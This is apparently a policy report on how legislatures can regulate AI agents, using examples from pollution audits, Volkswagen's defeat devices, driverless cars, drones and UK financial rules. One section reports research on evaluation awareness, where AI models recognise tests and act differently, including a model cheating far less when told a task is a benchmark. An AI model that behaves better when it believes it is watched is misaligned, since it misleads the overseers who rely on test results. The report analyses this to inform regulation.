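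Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an unchecked auditor can take the extra money and keep inventing readings. The researchers also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

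A law that lets the provider of an AI agent choose and pay its own auditor would recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Yet in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Accurate measurements can still mislead if the regulated party knows when they will happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of air monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particulates. Many of these monitors used to run only one day in six, on dates the EPA published a year ahead.

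In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that ran one day in six. Particulate pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. The pattern did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when a one-in-six-day monitor closed.

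Local governments, as well as factories, probably responded to the monitoring schedule. They face penalties when their county exceeds the limits. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to cut pollution. The warnings presumably did some good, but they made the county's air look cleaner than it usually was.

The EPA had chosen part-time monitoring to save money. It estimated in 1993 that running a site cost about $21,000 a year with monitoring every sixth day and $41,000 with daily monitoring. Zou calculates that part-time monitoring at roughly 600 sites saved about $12 million a year, while the whole network cost $48 million.

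The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a bigger gap between monitored and unmonitored days, using data from 2014 to 2020. Near monitors that ran one day in three, particulate pollution was about 9 percent higher on average on the days they were off. The results for one-in-six-day monitors were inconclusive. Of the 173 sites where the air was worse on unmonitored days, 31 would have gone from meeting the limit to breaching it if the EPA had counted the difference.

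Pollution was also about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. These monitors have no scheduled days off, so the published calendar cannot explain the difference. The inspector general suggested that state and local agencies could be scheduling maintenance for days when they expect bad air, but found no proof that any had. Industry representatives told the EPA that timing production around the monitors would not be economical.

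In Texas, a state agency gave one company air readings at five-minute intervals. According to a media report cited by the inspector general, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep readings low at a nearby monitor. A benefits regulator could make the same mistake by showing a contractor a running count of the errors auditors had found, since a contractor well below the cap in October could be less careful for the rest of the year.

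The EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to screen regularly for suspicious monitors. It had used fixed dates partly because random dates are expensive when a technician has to visit each site to collect the filter. An auditor of benefit claims, by contrast, can pick any claim from the year's records at no extra cost.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests without knowing their dates, because software in its diesel cars detected when a test was under way. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from the 2009 to 2016 model years, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that 11 million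 vehicles worldwide had such software.

A small research project exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It hired West Virginia University, where Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens that had met the nitrogen oxide limit in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

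Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, put the project's funding at about $69,000. The road tests were in spring 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software until September 2015.

American regulators had been relatively strict. ICCT (2015) reports that they repeated manufacturers' tests on about 15 percent of vehicles before sale, while European authorities repeated none. In Europe, only some countries tested cars already on the road, and a bad result had no legal consequences. American regulators still missed the cheating for years, because repeating a test doesn't help if the car can detect it.

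Besides other settlements, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, or about $7,300 for each American car. If its managers had put their chance of being caught at 5 percent, the expected penalty would have been about $365 per car. They also had reason to expect a much smaller penalty, since the company had settled an earlier American case about defeat devices for $120,000 in 1974, according to Carder and colleagues.

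### AI models that recognise evaluations

Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Developers' reports suggest that it has become common among leading models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes detected a test without mentioning it, so reading a model's written reasoning underestimates how often it detects tests.

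Chinese models can also detect safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), a lab called Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

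A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Sonnet 5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, found a much larger effect in a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. On a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34 percent of attempts. That fell to 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered only one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.

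In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models acted when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved performance in one direction, and an incorrect description moved it in the other.

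The comparison with Volkswagen is therefore only partly right. Its cars were always cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, whereas an AI model may do better or worse in a test. Volkswagen also installed its software to cheat, while a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A law that banned only software designed to cheat would not cover such a model. A drafter could instead require the provider to measure its agent's error rates in tests and in use, and to explain any large difference, whatever caused it.

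Even developers' own measurements may leave it unclear how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic counted the test transcripts in which awareness of the test shaped what the model did, and found more than for earlier models. But the post criticises the report for giving little or no indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know both to correct a test score.

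### Tests before release and monitoring in use

Testing an agent before release can prevent harm to the first people it deals with, which monitoring cannot do. Testing is essential when a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible. But passing is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

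Regulators can make tests harder to recognise. After the Volkswagen case, Carder and colleagues suggested using surprise or periodically updated driving cycles, along with emissions measurements on the road. For the benefits agent, regulators could similarly replay old claims in a copy of the agency's real system, leaving the spelling mistakes, missing pages and badly scanned payslips uncorrected. Test claims written by a software company are likely to be tidier, so an agent might recognise them as tests.

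A simpler solution for monitoring in use is to randomly recheck claims the agent has already decided, which gives it no test to recognise. The agent could still behave differently if it could tell that someone was watching live, so the regulator should rely more on records than on visits.

The benefits law could use both methods. The agency would need good results on realistic past claims before switching the agent on, and good results from rechecks to keep it on. For the first few months, the agency could have a caseworker read each refusal before issuing it, so that early mistakes hurt fewer people. If the error rate was much higher in use than in the test, the regulator would know not to trust the same test for the next version.

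### Who checks, and who pays

The table lists several ways regulators can get information about an agent, who would probably pay for each in the benefits example, and what each would miss.

| Method | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous logs | The agency for storage, the regulator for analysis | Whether a recorded decision was right, and events that somebody mislabelled |
| Random re-decision of claims | The agency, about £60,000 a year in the example | Facts that never reached the file, and people who gave up before claiming |
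| Auditors paid from a central fund | All users of such agents through a levy, or taxpayers | Problems outside the audit's scope, and collusion that develops over time |
| Incident reports | The agency, in staff time | Failures that the agency does not notice or prefers to hide |
| Complaints | The claimant in time and effort, then whoever investigates | People who do not know they were wronged, cannot face complaining, or were overpaid |

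Logs are cheap to keep, but somebody has to analyse them. The EPA's 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency examined about 20 data points in detail. The inspector general estimated that the agency would submit 446,004 data points for fine particulates alone over the three years the audit covered. The benefits agent, at 8,000 actions a day, would produce about two million log entries a year.

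The people who keep the logs also decide how to label what went wrong. American air agencies have 143 codes for qualifying a reading or explaining why it is missing, and the EPA leaves them to interpret the codes. A benefits agency can similarly decide which claims to log as "withdrawn", which is another reason to sample from all claims received.

The deterrence condition also applies to incident reports. If an agency pays the same £1 million penalty whether it reports a serious failure or the regulator discovers it, the agency can expect to pay less by staying quiet, because the regulator might not find out. The law can change this by penalising concealment much more heavily than a failure that the agency reports promptly. Protecting staff who report failures without permission would also help.

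Complaints are the only method in the table that starts with the person harmed, and they can reveal problems missing from the files, such as a letter sent to an old address. They are a poor measure of error rates because some groups complain much more than others. The regulator could use complaints and incident reports to decide where to look, but rely on random re-decisions when penalizing breaches of the cap.

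A central fund needs a permanent source of money. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the experiment. A levy of 60p per claim would cover the £60,000 cost of the benefits agency's rechecks, and the agency would pay the same whatever the auditors found. However, the agency should not choose its own auditor, because the auditor would then still have a reason to please it.

### Small bodies and stretched regulators

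Checking costs only 60p a claim because the agency handles 100,000 claims. A council with 3,000 claims a year would have to recheck all of them, at £20 each, to match the agency's sample. That would use up much of what it saved by using an agent. Small councils could share an audit if they used the same agent with the same settings, although a good joint result could hide poor results at one council whose scanned documents were unreadable.

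The regulator's budget may be an even tighter constraint. Suppose 500 agencies and contractors use such agents. Auditing one in five each year would take 150,000 hours, or about 100 full-time experts, and cost £6 million. A regulator with ten experts could audit only ten organisations a year, so the chance of catching the contractor in the earlier example would fall to 1.2 percent. The penalty would then have to exceed £25 million to deter the contractor.

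Gardhouse and colleagues expect enforcement of the EU's AI Act to face this sort of problem. They argue that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. Agents also complicate the division of responsibilities between national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office, which could delay action when something goes wrong. They also say occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents effectively or step in when necessary.

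A legislature should therefore ask its regulator how many organisations the rule would cover and how many it could properly audit each year. If the regulator could audit very few, a cap on errors may be almost unenforceable. A simple design standard that the regulator can enforce everywhere might then protect claimants better, as long as the step it requires does some good by itself. The 14-day hold on refusals is one example, because software can verify it and staff cannot meet it by rushing through cases.

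### Using AI to check AI

These costs may fall, because AI can help to measure results. For example, the inspector general's study of air monitors compared over two million records from 1,187 monitoring sites with pollution estimates from a model trained on satellite, weather and ground data. Nobody could have done that by hand, and the EPA's air quality office has suggested running an automated screen almost in real time.

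The method can show that the air was dirtier when a monitor was off, but not why, and at some sites the air was cleaner when the monitor was off. The estimates are also not fully independent of the ground monitors, because the model behind them was trained partly on those monitors' readings. If the readings are misleading, some of the bias could carry over into the estimates.

A benefits regulator could have a second AI system re-decide all 100,000 claims and send any disagreements to human experts. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2.6 percent, which breaches the 2 percent cap. The second system flags 70 percent of the agent's 2,600 mistakes and 1 percent of its correct decisions, so the experts read about 2,800 files and confirm 1,820 mistakes. If the regulator counted only those mistakes, it would report an error rate of 1.8 percent and wrongly conclude that the agency had complied.

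The agent and the checker agreed on the other 780 mistakes, perhaps because both misread the same kind of foreign payslip. The regulator can estimate the number of these mistakes by having experts read a random 1,000 of the undisputed claims, where they would find about eight errors. In total, the experts would have read about 3,800 files. A plain random sample of 3,000 would have measured the error rate about as precisely with less work.

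In this example, then, the checker's advantage is that it finds 1,820 mistakes the agency can correct, compared with about 78 in the plain sample. It does not make the error rate cheaper to measure. A checker that disputed fewer sound decisions would reduce the experts' workload, and checkers will probably improve. The regulator would still need the random sample to find out what a new checker was missing. It should also choose the checker itself, because a provider choosing its own would have the same reason to pick a lenient one as the plants in Gujarat had when they hired their auditors.

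## Rules rewritten for driverless cars, drones and financial services

Lawmakers in three other fields have already had to deal with rules that assumed a person was in control. Car makers built vehicles that operate without drivers, delivery companies wanted to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight, and banks began giving AI agents work that no employee watches step by step. Each field is replacing its old rules differently, and so far only driving has much evidence on the results.

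### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that covers most of Europe, provides that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". National traffic laws likewise forbid *a driver* to speed or run a red light. American federal vehicle standards define the driver as the occupant seated "immediately behind the steering control system".

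Rules that assume a human driver can fail even when somebody is in the driver's seat. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The law could hold a human driver responsible, but that driver's job was to watch a machine for hours in case it made a mistake, which people do badly.

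Police have nobody to ticket when a car has no driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it go and later explained that their citation books had no box for "robot".

Equipment standards caused a third problem. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the American standards, told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the "driver" under several of them. But the brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA could not interpret that requirement to cover software. Regulators can interpret a word for a role, such as "driver", to include software, but they usually have to amend a rule that refers to a part of the body.

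NHTSA has been making such amendments slowly. In 2022 it rewrote its crash protection standards so that vehicles without manual controls must protect a passenger sitting where the driver would have sat. In September 2025 it announced three more sets of changes, covering gear selection, lights, and windscreen wipers and defrosters. The wiper requirement, for example, assumes that someone needs to see through the windscreen. In the meantime, a manufacturer can apply to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year by showing that its design is as safe as one that complies. This is an equivalence clause, but the cap makes it more suitable for trials than for commercial operation.

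The United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places, has a longer list of proposed changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), expert groups searched the existing regulations for provisions that affect automated vehicles, and by June 2026 they had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations. A legislature that searched its whole statute book for assumptions of human involvement should probably expect a similar amount of work.

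### Who answers for the driving

Since July 2022, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met while a suitable automated system is driving. This makes driverless cars possible under the treaty, but someone must still be responsible for what they do.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the government authorises the car. This "authorised self-driving entity" is usually the manufacturer or software developer. The "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could take over, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is driving, but must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car is designed to travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must look after the journey.

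The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the roads to become safer overall. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, but the Act puts no number on it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how regulators will measure whether vehicles meet the standard.

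The Act still assumes human involvement in one situation, but it supports that assumption unusually well. A car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. Authorisation depends on whether the user could notice the demand and would have enough time to respond, and on whether the car could cope safely if the user did nothing. The Act therefore keeps a role for the user, makes the company responsible for the conditions the user needs, and provides for the user failing to respond, none of which the benefits rule does for its caseworkers.

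A separate California law covers traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026 it has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company behind the car, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The law sets no fine for a notice, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Driverless cars must also carry a device through which emergency workers can speak to a person at the company.

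That power matters more than a ticket would. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Permits protect the public only if the regulator learns what happened, which is why the British Act makes it a crime for a company to hide or misstate safety information.

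The new UN regulation relies even more on what the manufacturer can demonstrate. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must run a safety management system and show that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. It shows this with a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

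A parallel set of rules has the same structure and covers countries, such as the United States, that belong to a different UN agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. These rules are mostly management-based. They require a manufacturer to prove that its vehicles are safe enough, but leave the approving authority to decide much of what counts as proof.

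The first of the two is not yet law. United Nations (2026), the formal notice to member countries, still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless too many countries object. The motoring federation FIA welcomed both sets of rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned that they are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

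### Crash rates against human drivers

The best evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) counts Waymo crashes on trips with no human driver in four American cities up to January 2025. The counts come from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

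The researchers calculated the human crash rate by dividing crashes in police records by estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. They counted only passenger vehicles, and they excluded motorways because Waymo's service did not yet use them. They also adjusted for minor injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and for Waymo driving more in the busier parts of each city.

Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes causing serious injury or death were down 85 percent, but this estimate is much less precise, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent, because such crashes are rare for human drivers too. In a later update covering 127 million miles to September 2025, Waymo reported 91 percent fewer of these serious crashes.

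These differences are so large that only a very bad benchmark could account for all of them. But Waymo employs the researchers and chose the cities, most of which have little snow. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars, so a regulator who used them to approve a competitor would be assuming that all automated driving is alike.

Deaths are still too few to compare. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, which is about a fifth of the distance RAND's calculation requires.

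The human benchmark is also an average, which is lower than the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) came closer to that standard in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* by modelling a driver who is sober and always watching the road. They tested this model and Waymo's system in simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona. The modelled driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 percent. Waymo's advantage over a good driver therefore looks much smaller than its advantage over the average driver, and the estimate depends on a small number of simulated crashes.

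Crash rates can also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, without injuring any children. The cars kept doing it after Waymo changed their software, so the company announced a recall in December. A law that only limited injuries would not have applied until a child was hurt. The British Act addresses this by requiring vehicles to drive legally as well as safely, and California's notices serve a similar purpose.

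One advantage of judging driverless cars by their crash rate is that regulators don't have to decide how much the software and the human staff each contribute to safety. Waymo, for example, employs remote staff who provide guidance when a car's software has low confidence about what to do. The crash rate measures how safely the cars and staff operate together.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

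American drone law still relies on human eyesight. Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, in force since 2016, the pilot of a small commercial drone, or an observer working with the pilot, must be able to see it throughout the flight without binoculars or a camera. The stated purpose is for that person to know where the drone is and where it is heading, look out for other aircraft and hazards, and make sure that the drone endangers nobody.

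This is better drafting than "a person must meaningfully review each decision", because a reader can consider each reason separately and ask what else might satisfy it. A satellite receiver can report the drone's position more accurately than a pilot watching from half a mile away, but it is harder to replace the pilot for spotting a low-flying helicopter.

The rule failed by ruling out the most useful flights, not by causing crashes. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* gives the example of disasters, where the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles but a drone must stay within view of its pilot or a network of observers. Operators could ask the FAA for a waiver, and many did. DLA Piper (2025) calls the result a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions".

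The FAA proposed a replacement, Part 108, in August 2025. The main change is that Part 108 is for organisations, whereas Part 107 is for individual remote pilots, according to a table by AirData, which sells software to drone operators. Part 108 would also cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 under Part 107. The operating organisation would hold the permit or certificate, and its staff would not need pilots' licences.

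Under the proposal, each organisation would still name people to oversee its drone flights. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of the flights, and flight coordinators would monitor them and step in where they could. One coordinator could look after several drones. The supervisor's job is more like a senior manager's than a pilot's, because the supervisor makes sure that the organisation is fit to fly.

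Much of the proposal prescribes means rather than outcomes, although DLA Piper describes it as performance-based. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would have to stay below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled places with boundaries approved by the FAA. These design standards are sensible because an inspector can check a height limit from the flight log, whereas a very small risk of collision is hard to measure.

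#### The dispute over who gives way

The hardest part of the old rule to replace was having a person watch for other aircraft. Pilots are supposed to see and avoid each other, but when a drone is out of its operator's sight, nobody is watching. The FAA's answer was to rely partly on electronics. Drones would have to keep clear of crewed aircraft that broadcast their position with ADS-B Out equipment, as many do.

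The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). This would not apply around airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) calls the requirement the most contested provision in the proposal because it would reverse a basic rule of the air.

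The proposal also introduces a new assumption about humans, that a pilot spraying crops from an old aeroplane will see a drone and give way to it. A small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. The proposal removes the duty to look from the person on the ground, who could concentrate on one drone, and leaves part of that duty with a pilot who may not know the drone exists. Drafters who remove a person from a rule should check whether that person's work has passed to someone else.

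The FAA seems to have recognised the difficulty. In January 2026 it reopened public comment on this provision and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. A later report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Ryan, found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by an executive order. It sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but the text was not public. The rule was still at that office on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress. The final version may treat the right of way differently.

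There are therefore no results from Part 108, and there is little experience under the existing exemptions. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones, flying beyond their operators' sight, hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. An observer at the site might have noticed the crane, at least before the second drone hit it. But one accident isn't enough to tell whether such flights are more dangerous than the delivery vans they replace, and nobody has published a comparison for drones as thorough as the one for Waymo.

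### Banks, agents and named managers

British financial regulators had to decide who should answer for a large organisation's mistakes well before AI agents arrived. Before 2016, they approved people for important posts in banks but did not make each of them answerable for a defined part of the business. Many people helped run the banks, but after the 2008 financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

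The Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most other financial firms, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. The manager need not have approved, or even seen, the transaction that went wrong.

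A second change, in July 2023, was the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Previously, firms had to pay "due regard" to these customers' interests and treat them fairly. Neither this duty nor the regime for managers requires a person to carry out a particular step, so both apply to a bank's AI agent without amendment.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which wrote the Consumer Duty, draws that conclusion itself. It says its approach focuses on outcomes and gives firms flexibility instead of "detailed and prescriptive rules", and it plans no extra regulations for AI.

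TSB, a British bank, is a good test case for holding named individuals responsible for technology. In 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed so badly that many customers could not use them. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly.

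Abarca had real influence over the supplier and the decision to go ahead, unlike the captain of the *John S. McCain*, who had not designed the ship's confusing steering system. Naming a person is fair, and may change what the organisation does, when that person controls the money, the staffing or the launch date. But cases against individual managers have been rare, and Abarca's fine was small compared with TSB's, so the evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weaker than the argument for it.

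#### Where the existing rules run out

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that outcome duties and named managers will be enough. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a person to be involved in everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden also suggested that finance may need better ways of governing agents and deciding who is accountable for them.

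Most of Breeden's speech was about questions that regulators have yet to answer, including how customers should give consent, and it did not rule out a role for people. British payment rules generally require customers to prove who they are with two out of three things: something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Those checks suit a person who approves one payment at a time, but they work badly when someone tells an agent to "refill my fridge" and it makes a dozen purchases over a month. Breeden asked how customers should authorise many transactions at once, and who should pay when an agent gets one wrong. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

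Trading raises a different problem, because many firms' agents could react to the same news by selling at once, making a fall in prices much worse even though each agent had followed its instructions. No firm's senior manager would have failed, and no single reviewer could have foreseen it. Breeden suggested that regulators consider "circuit breakers or kill switches" that limit or stop trading across a whole market. That would be a design standard for a harm that an outcome duty on each firm can't address. The problem isn't urgent yet, since trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

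Responsibility is harder to assign when consumers use their own AI agents. On 30 October 2026 the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications, who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), issued a joint statement. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. An earlier DRCF paper on agentic AI that year, as summarised by the law firm A&O Shearman, said that an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agent is.

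That principle is clear when a bank uses an agent to answer its customers, but less clear when a customer's agent, built by a technology company, gives instructions to the bank. The technology company may not be a regulated financial firm, in which case it has no senior managers for the FCA to hold to account. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that some agents will need authorisation from launch, while others may start regulated activity later, for instance when they begin to move money or arrange loans. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

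Some requirements for human involvement have also stayed or returned. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and consumers to keep control of them. The Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, found the overall framework sound. But TLT, a law firm, reports that the review expects firms using AI against fraud to keep "meaningful human control" where decisions affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers. That phrase has the same weakness as "meaningfully review". According to Freshfields (2026), the review also expects both the managers' regime and the Consumer Duty to come under growing pressure as AI systems start to act for firms and customers.

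### Comparing the three

| | Driving | Drones | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved to the organisation | Responsibility for how the car drives | Responsibility for the flight, under a company permit or certificate (proposed) | Little, because the firm already answered for its systems; since 2016 named managers answer as well |
| Human requirements that survived | A user-in-charge who can take over in some cars; someone for emergency workers to talk to | A supervisor and flight coordinators; pilots of some crewed aircraft who must give way | Senior managers; the customer's consent; human control of some decisions |
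| Measurable outcome | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | Collisions, which are too rare to compare | Refunds, complaints and losses, but no unit for a "good outcome" |
| Known results | Far fewer injury crashes at one company | None yet under the new rule | A few penalties for managers; little evidence on agents |

Driving has advantages for outcome-based rules that most other uses of AI lack. Crashes are hard to hide, and police, hospitals and insurers record them independently of the company. Miles are easy to count, and people have driven the same streets for a century, so there is a human record to compare with. A wrongly refused benefit claim is much easier to miss than a crash. A benefits agency can easily count its claims, but it would have to build the human record by rechecking caseworkers' old decisions.

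Even with these advantages, no legislature in the examples has replaced advance approval with a simple limit on crashes. Britain and the UN forum both want the company to show that its vehicles are safe before they carry the public, and California can suspend a permit after a single serious failure. Crash data help regulators judge whether the approval was justified. Waymo earned its record under permits, so that record does not by itself prove that outcome rules work.

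Financial regulation shows that regulators can hold an organisation responsible for its systems without a good measure of results, but the rules then depend heavily on the regulator's judgement of what was reasonable. This approach suits a regulator with many specialist supervisors and a few large banks to watch, but would be much less suitable for a welfare inspectorate with ten staff.

The rules in all three fields also leave some work to people outside the responsible organisation. The user-in-charge must respond to the car, the crop-spraying pilot may have to look out for the drone, and the bank's customer has to set sensible limits for an agent. Only the British driving law specifies in detail what happens if the person fails to do this work. Similarly, if benefits law dropped the caseworker's review and relied on appeals to catch the agent's mistakes, claimants would have to do the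 checking, unpaid and often without the file.

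## Deciding where to keep a human requirement

Some legislators will still want a person involved even if the rechecks show that the benefits agent makes fewer mistakes than any caseworker. One way to sort their reasons is to ask whether they would still object to removing the person if everyone knew the agent never made a mistake. If a legislator would drop the objection, it was about accuracy, and the human requirement should last only until better evidence arrives. A cap on errors can't replace the human requirement if the objection remains.

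### When nobody can wait for the results

Some harms are too rare for anyone to measure the risk in time, and so large that society can't afford to learn from the first one. If a person would stop at least some of these disasters, a legislature has a reason to require one. The person doesn't need to be very good at it. If a share *p* of actions would cause a loss *L*, and reviewers stop a share *H* of those, reviewing an action is worth up to

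*p* × *H* × *L*.

If one action in a million would cause £1 billion of damage, and reviewers stop one in ten of those damaging actions, each review prevents an average of £100 of damage.

Nobody knows *H*, the share of disasters that reviewers stop. If it is one in a thousand, a review is worth £1. The true share may be closer to that than to a higher figure, because people are worst at catching errors they rarely see.

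This objection is weaker when people make a few large decisions instead of many small ones. For example, a safety team that decides once or twice a year whether to release a frontier model can spend weeks on the evidence. A human requirement meant to guard against rare disasters therefore probably belongs at decisions like releasing a system, changing what it may do, or connecting it to something dangerous.

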